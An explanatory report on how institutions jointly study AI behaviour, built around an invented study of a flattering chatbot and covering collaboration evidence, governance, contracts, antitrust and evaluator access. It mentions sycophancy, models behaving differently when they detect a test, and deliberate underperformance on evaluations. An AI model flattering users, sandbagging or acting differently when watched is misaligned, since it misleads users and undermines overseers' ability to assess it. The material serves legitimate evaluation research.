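# Joint research on AI behaviour by several institutions: precedents and governance

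## What joint research on AI behaviour is and who does it

Research on AI behaviour is the empirical study of what artificial intelligence systems do. Researchers give a system inputs, record its answers and actions, and ask how often a behaviour occurs, under what conditions and why. The engineers who build a system usually aim instead to make it perform its intended task well. Research is joint when two or more institutions agree to share questions, access, data, tests or publication. Companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofit testing organisations now make such agreements, mostly about language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

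### Machine behaviour as a field

In *Machine behaviour*, an early statement of the field, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed studying intelligent machines roughly as ethologists study animals, by observing how the machines behave in different surroundings. The 23 authors came from departments of economics, anthropology, political science and biology as well as computer science, and three of them worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Google. They were concerned that most people who studied the behaviour of AI systems had also built them. These engineers rarely had training in experimental method, sampling or causal inference, while behavioural scientists had that training but often could not judge the AI techniques.

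Rahwan and colleagues argued for observing how machines behave, even though people write their code, because the code can be short and simple while the trained system is so complex that even its makers struggle to interpret it. Companies also keep the code, model structure and training data of the most widely used systems secret, so outsiders often see only the inputs and outputs.

"Machine behaviour" borrows four kinds of question from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. Mechanism concerns what triggers and produces a behaviour, and development concerns how the machine acquired it. Function concerns what the behaviour achieves, and for whom, that makes it persist. Evolution concerns the earlier designs and market pressures that led to it. The paper also distinguishes within-machine studies, which compare one system across different conditions, from between-machine studies, which put several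 systems in the same condition.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) opens its chapter on behaviour with the article. More recent work distinguishes the study of behaviour more sharply from benchmarking, which scores systems on fixed tasks. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A score based on the discount would rate them equal. They also cite a real case from robotics, in which a controller that could only switch fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although running a physical machine that way can damage it. They distinguish their science of behaviour from interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, but regard the two as complementary.

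One objection is that talk of machine "behaviour" shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Rahwan and colleagues replied that when a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible, but it is still useful to study how dogs behave.

### An invented example: the flattering chatbot

Suppose a developer, the company that makes and runs an AI system, offers a chatbot to several million people. A university psychology group and a public AI institute join the developer to find out whether the chatbot flatters its users. The three institutions, the chatbot and all the numbers that follow are invented, but the behaviour is real. Its technical name is sycophancy, which Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) explains as excessive affirmation of users, even when their ideas are incorrect or dangerous. The term describes a pattern in the answers and does not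 imply that the chatbot wants to please.

The team writes 500 factual questions with known answers and puts each one to the chatbot in two separate conversations. In one, the user simply asks the question, and in the other, the user first confidently states a particular wrong answer. The chatbot gets 400 questions right when the user simply asks. The team drops the other 100, because a wrong answer to one of those may show only that the chatbot lacks the fact. On 60 of the 400, or 15 per cent, the chatbot switches to the user's wrong answer.

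Some of those switches could be chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. The team therefore runs the plain version again and gets the same wrong answers on 8 of the 400 questions, or 2 per cent. The user's stated opinion accounts for the difference of about 13 percentage points.

This measures how often one kind of flattery occurs. To learn when it happens, the team varies the conditions, for example by having the user claim to be a doctor, letting the conversation run to forty messages first, or making the user's own poetry the topic. The causes are harder to study. For mechanism, the team would want to read the chatbot's standing instructions, which may include one to be encouraging. For development, it would compare versions of the model before and after each stage of training. Function might depend on whether flattered users come back more often, which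 only usage records can show. For evolution, the team would need the history of the product, including what the developer carried over from earlier chatbots.

### What exactly the researchers test

The chatbot in the example is a deployed system, which means that users interact with a model combined with instructions, filters and tools such as web search. These additions matter because the same model can answer differently under different instructions. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) therefore emphasises what AI agents do in practice and in context over what their designers intended.

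A developer can change a deployed system at any time. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, the OpenAI models tested were those then running ChatGPT. By the time the results were published in August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025). Likewise, the rate of 15 per cent describes the invented chatbot in the week of the test, and may no longer hold if the developer rewrites the instructions a week later.

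A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one moment in its training. It stays fixed, so two laboratories can be sure they are testing the same model, and a series of checkpoints can show when in training the flattery appeared. But a checkpoint alone lacks the product's instructions and filters, so it may flatter more or less than the chatbot people use.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. They call the unedited version, which developers usually hide from users, the raw chain of thought. In the example, the raw chain of thought might contain the correct answer while the reply gives the user's wrong one, which would make it unlikely that the model erred because it didn't know the answer. The raw chain of thought is evidence of how the model reached its answer, but not necessarily a complete record.

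Safeguards are measures that keep a system from producing harmful output. Some are outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and others come from training, such as the model's own refusals. Testers sometimes ask a developer to switch off the external safeguards so that they don't interrupt the test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for some of their tests. The results then describe a system that ordinary users don't have access to.

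A judge model is an AI model that researchers use to score another model's answers. The 500 factual questions don't need one, because a short program can compare each reply with the answer key. But it takes judgement to tell whether the chatbot overpraises a weak poem, and a team with a hundred thousand replies to score cannot ask people to read them all. The judge model also makes mistakes (it may score flattering answers too highly, for example), so people have to check a sample of its scores.

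### Why one institution is rarely enough

The university could run the 500 questions with an ordinary account and get its 15 per cent, but it could learn little about the causes because the developer holds nearly all the relevant information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as the usual position of outsiders. Their access is often "black-box", meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see what happens in between, and the developer decides whether to allow even that. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a proposal for graded access, places full internal reports, test transcripts and analyses of how well the safeguards work at its third level, which it calls experimental.

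Usage data can also reveal errors that tests miss. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. If the invented chatbot flatters less whenever a conversation looks like a test, the 15 per cent figure is too low, and adding more test questions will not reveal the error. The real conversations that the developer stores might reveal it.

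The developer has the access and the staff to do the work alone, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer, and readers cannot check a finding that rests on secret material. Anthropic concedes the second point in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), writing that it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its remedy is to let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

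For that to help, the outsiders must be independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets minimum requirements for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on what they find. By that standard, a psychology group that also earned large consulting fees from the developer would not qualify, however good its experiments. Besides independence, the psychologists bring knowledge of how to design a study of flattery, which Rahwan and colleagues found missing among engineers.

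A government institute brings a public mandate to joint research, so it can act for people who use the chatbot or live with its effects but have no contract with any of the researchers. It may also get deeper access to models than a university does. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites as examples of deeper access the tests that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran on models before their release. But a public institute's mandate also comes with interests of its own. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, states that the centre will advocate for US interests in international discussions of AI testing. A public institute can therefore be independent of the developer and still have a stake in which methods other countries adopt.

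### Joint programmes and parallel studies

A joint programme is research in which institutions have agreed to share one or more of their questions, access, data, tests and publication. In a parallel study, several institutions examine the same system without such an agreement. Suppose the university and the public institute had tested the chatbot separately in the same month, and the university found a flattery rate of 15 per cent while the institute found 6 per cent. They might have used different questions, dates or settings for the randomness of the answers. Without a shared record, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had changed or the tests differed. Much of the work in a joint programme goes into preventing this. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that when US, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model together in late 2024, their technical experts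 met weekly and documented such settings.

If parallel studies by two groups that never spoke to each other both arrive at about 15 per cent, their agreement is better evidence than the same result from a joint programme, where both groups use one set of questions and would repeat any flaw in it. A group that works alone also doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation and has less reason to soften its findings. However, Rahwan and colleagues noted that outside researchers may have to break a platform's terms of service, for example by setting up fake personas, and that it was unclear whether this exposed them to civil or criminal penalties. An agreement with the developer can remove that legal risk, but it also gives the developer a say in the research.

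Joint programmes on AI behaviour, and the older collaborations that serve as models for them, take five main forms:

- An exchange between rival developers, in which each company tests the other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.
- A network of government institutes that develops common methods and tests, such as the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).
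- Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have; OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.
- An open volunteer consortium, which researchers join under common rules, as in BigScience, the collaboration that built the language model BLOOM.
- A partnership between a company and academics, such as Meta's work with university researchers on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election.

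The flattery study most resembles a partnership between a company and academics, with a public institute as the third member. So far the members have agreed only on the research question. They have not decided who picks the test items, who may read users' conversations, or whether the developer sees the report before the public does.

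## Choosing a form and writing the agreement

The three institutions behind the flattery study have a research question but no agreement. Before they write one, they should ask whether they need to work together, because research on scientific collaboration suggests that each extra institution has drawbacks.

### What the evidence on collaboration shows

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They recorded how the researchers coordinated, for example by dividing responsibility for tasks and sharing knowledge. They also recorded the projects' outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects with more coordination had more outcomes, but projects with more universities had less coordination and fewer outcomes. In a mediation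 analysis, which tests whether one factor accounts for the link between two others, insufficient coordination accounted for the lower outcomes of projects with more universities.

The same two researchers had published a smaller study in 2005, of 62 NSF projects from 1998 and 1999. Projects that spanned many disciplines reported as many good results as those that spanned few, but projects that spanned many universities coordinated worse and reported fewer good results. Meeting in person reduced this disadvantage somewhat. This suggests that having researchers from different employers is a greater risk to the flattery study than combining psychologists and engineers.

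Neither study assigned universities to projects at random, so harder projects may have attracted more partners. Both also concern universities, which resemble each other more than they resemble a company or a government institute. Cummings (2010) later listed differences between universities that might make coordination harder, including their ethics-review procedures, intellectual property agreements and overhead charges. A developer probably differs from a university on all of these. *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review by the US National Academies, warns that most advice on research teams comes from studies of teams in general. It still recommends that teams write a charter and that funders pay for meetings and team-building, which ordinary research grants often don't cover.

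Coordination becomes harder as partners join because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of partners. A programme with n partners contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may have something to settle, such as the transfer of a data set. Four partners form 6 pairs, while twelve form 66. If one of the twelve acts as coordinator and the others deal only with it, 11 links are enough, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck, and the others depend on it to pass things on accurately.

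The number of people may matter as well as the number of employers. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They used a disruption index, D = (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper with F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20 scores 0.4, meaning it has partly displaced the work it built on. A negative score means that later researchers mostly cite the paper together with its predecessors, so it has developed that earlier work.

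The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* found that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size on disruption remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, which include much AI research and publish mainly at conferences that the data did not cover.

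Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They point out that larger teams cite more references, and that a longer reference list makes later papers more likely to count towards B or R, which lowers the score. The trend reversed when they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists matched those of single authors in length. It also reversed under a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results.

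Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, objecting that the new index gives obscure references the same weight as the main ones. The old index gives 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers a negative score, and the new one rates 106 of those 107 as disruptive. They also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that papers by teams were still more likely than those by single authors to be among the 5 per cent with the lowest D. That result answers part of the criticism, but it concerns the lowest scores and Huang and Xie's reversal concerns averages, so both could be true.

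The dispute matters little for the flattery study. Measuring how often a known behaviour occurs in an existing product is developmental work, which large teams do well on either view. If Wu and colleagues are right, small groups have an advantage in looking for behaviours nobody has described yet.

### When separate studies are better

A more direct argument for working apart concerns errors. Suppose the chatbot has a fault, and the university and the public institute each have a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both miss it with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If their errors are correlated, the probability is

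p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each team's chance of missing the fault and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 one team's miss gives no information about the other's, and at ρ = 1 they always miss the fault together. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5 per cent. A second independent team would have cut the risk from 30 per cent to 9, a gain of 21 points. The correlated team cuts it by 10.5 points, exactly half as much.

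Teams that never talk to each other can still make correlated errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. The researchers then ran a million test cases on every version. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, in some cases eight at once. The researchers had suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and the students named similar parts as the most difficult.

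A second version can still be useful when it isn't independent of the first. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can improve reliability usefully even without independence. The gain disappears when the teams share the faulty part. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that used the same constants, so they always agreed on a satellite's status code, even when the code was wrong. The errors were found only on a second pass through the data, which included reading the catalogue's own definitions. In the flattery study, a shared answer key could cause the same problem.

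Judge models are another likely source of shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes correlate, more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Adding more judges may therefore help less than expected. When *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, the majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

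Separate studies are therefore better when each team can access the system without the other's help and the greatest risk is a flaw in the test, as with the flattery rate itself. A joint study is better when the question requires something only one partner holds, such as training checkpoints or usage records. Partners can also combine the two approaches by sharing access and a record of dates, model versions and settings, but writing their own questions, choosing judge models from different developers and exchanging results only when both have finished.

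CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, works in a similar way on a much larger scale. Separate collaborations run its two general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, which use detectors of different design on the same accelerator. In July 2012, each collaboration announced evidence of the Higgs boson.

### Five forms of organisation

If the partners decide to work together, they have to agree on who makes decisions, who pays, who may join and what holds them to their promises. Existing collaborations have handled these questions very differently.

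| Collaboration | Who decides | Who pays | Who may join | What binds the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS and CMS | A board with one vote per institution | Institutions and their funders | Institutions that the board admits | Binding general conditions, plus memoranda without legal force |
| BigScience | Working groups and a core of organisers | French public bodies for the computer; employers for staff time | Volunteer researchers | An ethical charter, and a licence for the model |
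| NIST consortium | NIST, with advice from working groups | Each member, for its own work | Organisations that NIST accepts | A research agreement with NIST |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Developers of the most advanced models | Membership terms and a 2025 agreement on sharing information |
| Government network | Ten members by consensus, with a coordinator | Member governments | Governments | Shared statements of good practice |

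ATLAS and CMS each have more than 3,000 members, according to Wells's *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments* (2024). Collaborations that large could hardly function without representatives, so every institution, whatever its size, sends one to its collaboration's board. According to a CMS introduction for board members (2015), the CMS board meets six times a year and usually decides by consensus, only sometimes by vote. The ATLAS board elects a spokesperson to run the experiment day to day, for a two-year term and at most two terms in a row (ATLAS, *The Collaboration*).

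Joining ATLAS is slow and costs money. Its *Collaboration membership* describes how a new group usually works for about a year as the guest of an existing member before it applies. The board votes at a later meeting, and the body that represents the funders must endorse the decision. A full member makes an entry contribution, partly in equipment or software if it wishes. It then pays about 10,000 Swiss francs a year for each author with a doctorate, but nothing for students, and takes its share of shifts and data checks. Small institutes can form a cluster with a single vote, and a laboratory that wants to work on just one technical project can become a technical associate without paying. A joint programme on AI could offer technical associate status to a company that only supplies a testing tool.

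Wells calls CERN's General Conditions the legally binding basis for taking part. The memoranda that assign the work and the costs have less legal force. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation* (2014) states that it is not legally binding and that the experiment's success depends on everyone keeping to it. Its text follows a standard that, according to CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding on Maintenance and Operations* (2002), applies to all four large experiments at the accelerator.

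The memorandum still deals with disagreement in detail. A funder that wants to leave must give 18 months' notice and negotiate reasonable compensation. Disputes go first to the collaboration and then to the funders' review board. If a dispute between two funders persists, it goes to the president of CERN's governing council for arbitration. When the review board cannot agree on a budget or how to share it, the last agreed arrangement continues, so nobody can stop the detector by refusing to vote.

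Non-binding agreements probably work at CERN because each institution has put years of money and labour into a detector it cannot take away, and it needs the others to get any results. In research on a deployed system, the developer owns the system and could quickly close the researchers' accounts. The researchers have little to withhold in return, so they need a contract more than the physicists do.

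BigScience, which ran from 2021 to 2022, dealt with the problem of ownership by building its own model, BLOOM. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the project with two French public computing organisations, GENCI and IDRIS. More than 1,000 researchers took part, in working groups on subjects such as data, evaluation and law. BigScience never became a company or an association. Its ethical charter set out shared values, including openness, inclusivity and reproducibility. The project trained BLOOM on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, using a grant of computing time worth an estimated 3 million euros, so the volunteers' employers did not have to share the largest bill. BLOOM's licence lets anyone use the model but forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice, and anyone who distributes a modified version must keep the same restrictions. This form suits research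 on a model that the members have made themselves, but it would not have given them access to anyone else's chatbot.

One member can change a consortium's purpose, as the US government did with its own after a change of administration. The Department of Commerce launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium at NIST in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups. Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory may share staff and equipment with outsiders but may not pay them. In March 2025 the magazine Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. The revision removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. Three months later the department turned the AI Safety Institute into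 CAISI. The consortium survived, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House calls it the NIST AI Consortium and directs the department to convene it for work on measurement.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in advanced models. The agreement lets rival companies warn each other, but does not commit them to run joint experiments or publish anything. The members also have no common policy towards outsiders. The Forum writes in its report on third-party assessment that they often differ in what they want from assessors and how they work with them, so a university that wants to study two members' chatbots should expect to negotiate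 with each company separately.

Governments have chosen a looser form. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the new name as a shift from institutional safety frameworks towards comparable evaluation methods.

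Members have run tests together, but so far the network has mainly produced agreement on method. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should state an evaluation's purpose before developing it and report enough for others to repeat the analysis. They have not settled how flexible report templates should be, or which methods are too dangerous to share. A looser form makes it easier for ten governments with different policies to stay in the network, but it gives outside researchers no rights.

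### Seven clauses for the flattery study

None of the five forms fits the flattery study exactly. Three partners don't need an assembly, and since only one of them controls the chatbot, they shouldn't rely on goodwill. A short contract with a small board would suit them. They can keep technical details, such as the number of questions or the dates of the test runs, in an annex that the board may change without consulting lawyers. The contract might read as follows.

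1. Scope: The partners will measure how often the chatbot adopts a user's wrong answer, under what conditions and, as far as the records allow, why. The work will last twelve months. Any change to the purpose needs the signature of all three partners.
2. Decision rule: Each partner has one seat and one vote on the board. Two votes decide the budget and timetable, and if the board cannot agree, the last approved version continues. The university and the institute together decide the test questions, the analysis and the conclusions. No vote can oblige the developer to release material beyond what the annex lists.
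3. Confidentiality: Each partner will mark confidential material when it hands it over, and the others will protect it for three years. Users' conversations stay confidential without limit. The duty does not cover information that a partner already held, obtained lawfully elsewhere or must disclose by law.
4. Ownership: Each partner keeps what it brought. All three own the new test questions and scores, and each may use them in later research.
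5. Liability: Each partner pays for damage that its own staff cause through negligence. The developer will not take legal action against researchers for tests that follow the agreed plan, even if its ordinary terms of service forbid them.
6. Exit: Any partner may leave on 90 days' written notice. The others may go on using data that the departing partner has already shared, and during the notice period the developer will keep the tested version of the chatbot available.
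7. Ending: The agreement ends when the partners publish their final report, or after 18 months if that comes first. Within 60 days each partner will return or delete the others' confidential material. The university will keep the test records for five years so that others can check the results.

The scope clause prevents an easily overlooked misunderstanding about what kind of assessment the partners have agreed to. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between assessments that confirm a developer's own tests, those that apply different methods, and those that only provide the developer with expertise or staff. A developer might expect the institute to repeat the developer's internal flattery test with the same prompts, while the institute plans to write new ones. The words "will measure" could mean either, so the partners should specify in the annex which they intend. The requirement of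 three signatures prevents one party from rewriting the purpose alone, as one could at the NIST consortium.

The decision rule is a compromise that divides decisions by subject, so the developer controls its secrets and the researchers control the science. Requiring unanimity would let the developer block an unwelcome analysis. Few companies would sign an agreement that decided everything by simple majority, because the two outsiders could then demand any record they liked. The developer can still keep the annex short under this rule.

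The confidentiality and liability clauses need extra care when a partner is a public institute. The institute may be subject to freedom-of-information law and, if so, cannot promise complete secrecy. Some public bodies also cannot agree to cover another party's losses without limit. US federal agencies generally cannot, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. This is one reason to make each partner responsible for its own staff in the draft.

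A flattery test takes weeks, so if the developer leaves, ninety days is enough time for the researchers to finish a run on the version they have been studying. It would be far too short for a detector that takes years to build.

### When the partners are competitors

If only one developer takes part, the flattery study raises few questions of competition law. If a rival developer joins so that the researchers can compare two chatbots, the partners need legal advice before they exchange anything. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, a test called the "rule of reason".

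The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 for joint research and extended to production in 1993, offers research partners three kinds of protection:

- Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason.
- If the partners notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful private plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, with interest and costs, instead of the usual triple damages. On a loss of 2 million dollars, that means 2 million instead of 6.
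- A court can order a plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim to pay the partners' legal fees.

Even under the act, the government can sue the partners, and a court can order them to stop. The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so the partners must describe their objectives accurately and report new members. The agencies also publish a notice naming the partners, so those who want to keep their programme secret cannot use the act.

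The act covers the experimental study of observable facts and the exchange of research results, which includes a joint measurement of flattery. It excludes exchanges about costs, prices, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require, so comparing flattery rates carries much less legal risk than comparing subscriber numbers or launch plans. The act also excludes most agreements that restrict the products a partner may offer. If the two developers promised each other not to release any chatbot with a flattery rate above 5 per cent, the promise might benefit users, but ordinary antitrust law would apply to it. They would not be making such an agreement if each read the results and decided separately to hold back a model.

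In December 2024 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. These had included "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge an agreement, for instance when the partners together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. In early 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance. Partners can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. A programme with European partners faces separate rules. The EU's 2023 exemption for research and development agreements covers competitors only up to a combined market share of 25 per cent, which two leading chatbot companies could easily exceed.

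The university and the institute can lower the risk by acting as intermediaries between the two developers. Each company would send its usage records and release dates only to the researchers, under its own confidentiality terms. The researchers would give each company the detailed results for its own chatbot and a version of the comparison that reveals nothing about the other's business plans.

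## Getting access to the system

Under the draft contract for the flattery study, the developer can withhold anything that the annex does not list, so before signing, the researchers have to decide what they need to see and do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides that decision into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. Outside evaluators often get little of any of these.

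### From a public account to the company's records

Researchers using an ordinary account on the public product see the chatbot as its users do. They can estimate the flattery rate this way, and the developer reveals only what it already shows every customer. But the product's filters can hide what the underlying model would do, and limits on messages per account can keep the sample too small for a reliable result.

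A programming interface, or API, lets a program send thousands of questions to a model. Researchers can usually choose the model version, set the randomness of the answers and write their own instructions, so an API suits studies of the conditions under which a behaviour occurs. The API leaves out the product's own instructions unless the developer supplies them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, and METR relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The developer's main risk in offering an API is that a competitor may collect the answers in bulk and train its own model on them.

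Some interfaces also return the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. Researchers call this limited view of a model's internal workings grey-box access. Suppose the user's stated opinion raises the probability of the wrong answer from 5 to 30 per cent. The chatbot would still usually answer correctly, so the team would have to repeat the question many times to notice the change from the answers alone, but could see it immediately in the probabilities. The probabilities can also help outsiders work out details of the model's size and architecture.

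Researchers can test a model without its safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who got around them. Developers sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing for cybersecurity and biological risks used models both with and without safeguards. Researchers in the flattery study could use a helpful-only version to check whether a filter removes the most extravagant praise. However, a dishonest tester could use it to plan a cyberattack, and leaked notes on weak safeguards would help attackers.

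The raw chain of thought helps researchers distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI gave several testing organisations direct access to this text because deliberate underperformance might not be visible anywhere else. Developers have reason to guard the text, since a rival could use it to train a model.

Checkpoints show when in training a behaviour appeared. Researchers who have the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can also follow the activity inside the model as it answers, or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability emerges. This is called white-box access, and it creates a risk that the model will be stolen. To reduce that risk, the developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers run their analyses through an interface. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, can hide more from both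 the developer and the researchers, but everyone must still be online at the same time.

Using white-box access also requires computing power and specialised staff. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it retrained a copy to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders could have run experiments on that scale, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results, and changed the final procedure after their comments.

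An evaluator needs internal documents and interviews with employees to learn why a developer rewarded encouraging answers in training, or whether it knew that these answers kept users coming back. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such access can expose commercial plans and past mistakes. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, and its own computers become a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed METR's infrastructure in the other, and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either.

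### "Appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. *Expanding External Access* proposes an access level for each of the three.

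| Level | Standard in the code | What evaluators get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | State of the art | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | More innovative processes | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

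Access to a helpful-only model or to the raw chain of thought can count as black-box here, because the evaluator still sees only text that the model produces. "Black-box" in a report can therefore mean anything from an ordinary account to quite privileged access.

Time can limit an evaluation as much as access does. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest category of evaluation time in *Expanding External Access* is more than 20 business days. With that much time, evaluators can design tests specific to the model, fix faults in the tests and rerun them. But the developer has to assign staff for longer and may have to delay the release.

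The code would not help the flattery study much. It deals with systemic risks and singles out four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that agrees too readily about factual questions is closest to harmful manipulation, but a developer could reasonably argue that it falls short of that. The researchers would therefore have to secure access through the contract.

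### Pinning and logging versions

The chatbot may change while researchers are testing it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. A study of sycophancy run through ordinary accounts that week would have combined results from at least two versions of the model.

Researchers who use an API can often avoid this by pinning the version, which means requesting a model by a dated name instead of a general one that always leads to the newest release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou used dated versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) and found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that an early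 version of the test contained only primes. The March model had mostly answered "prime" whatever the number, and the June model mostly "composite", so the apparent collapse in ability was largely a change of default answer. Others could discover this because the versions were fixed.

A pinned version lasts only as long as the developer offers it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about a hundred papers relied on. After researchers objected, it kept the model available to them. The flattery contract requires the developer to preserve the tested version during a 90-day notice period, but a team that wants to repeat the study later would need that version for longer.

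Nobody outside the developer can pin the public product to one version, so for every reply the team should record the full conversation, the time, the account, the settings, the model name it requested and the model name the system returned. The developer should add a dated record of each change to the instructions, filters and tools. Even a pinned model can give different answers to the same question, partly because of how its servers group and process requests.

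The team can also rerun a fixed set of questions every week to detect unreported changes. If 15 per cent of 400 answers are flattering, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or about 1.8 percentage points. If two weekly runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.5 points. The rate would have to change by roughly 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the team could miss a smaller change.

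### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

A researcher without an agreement also risks losing their account. Developers' terms commonly forbid users to reverse-engineer a system or get around its safeguards, and make no general exception for research. Automated misuse-detection systems may react to a safety test as they would to an attack. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills, and the company banned Southen's account.

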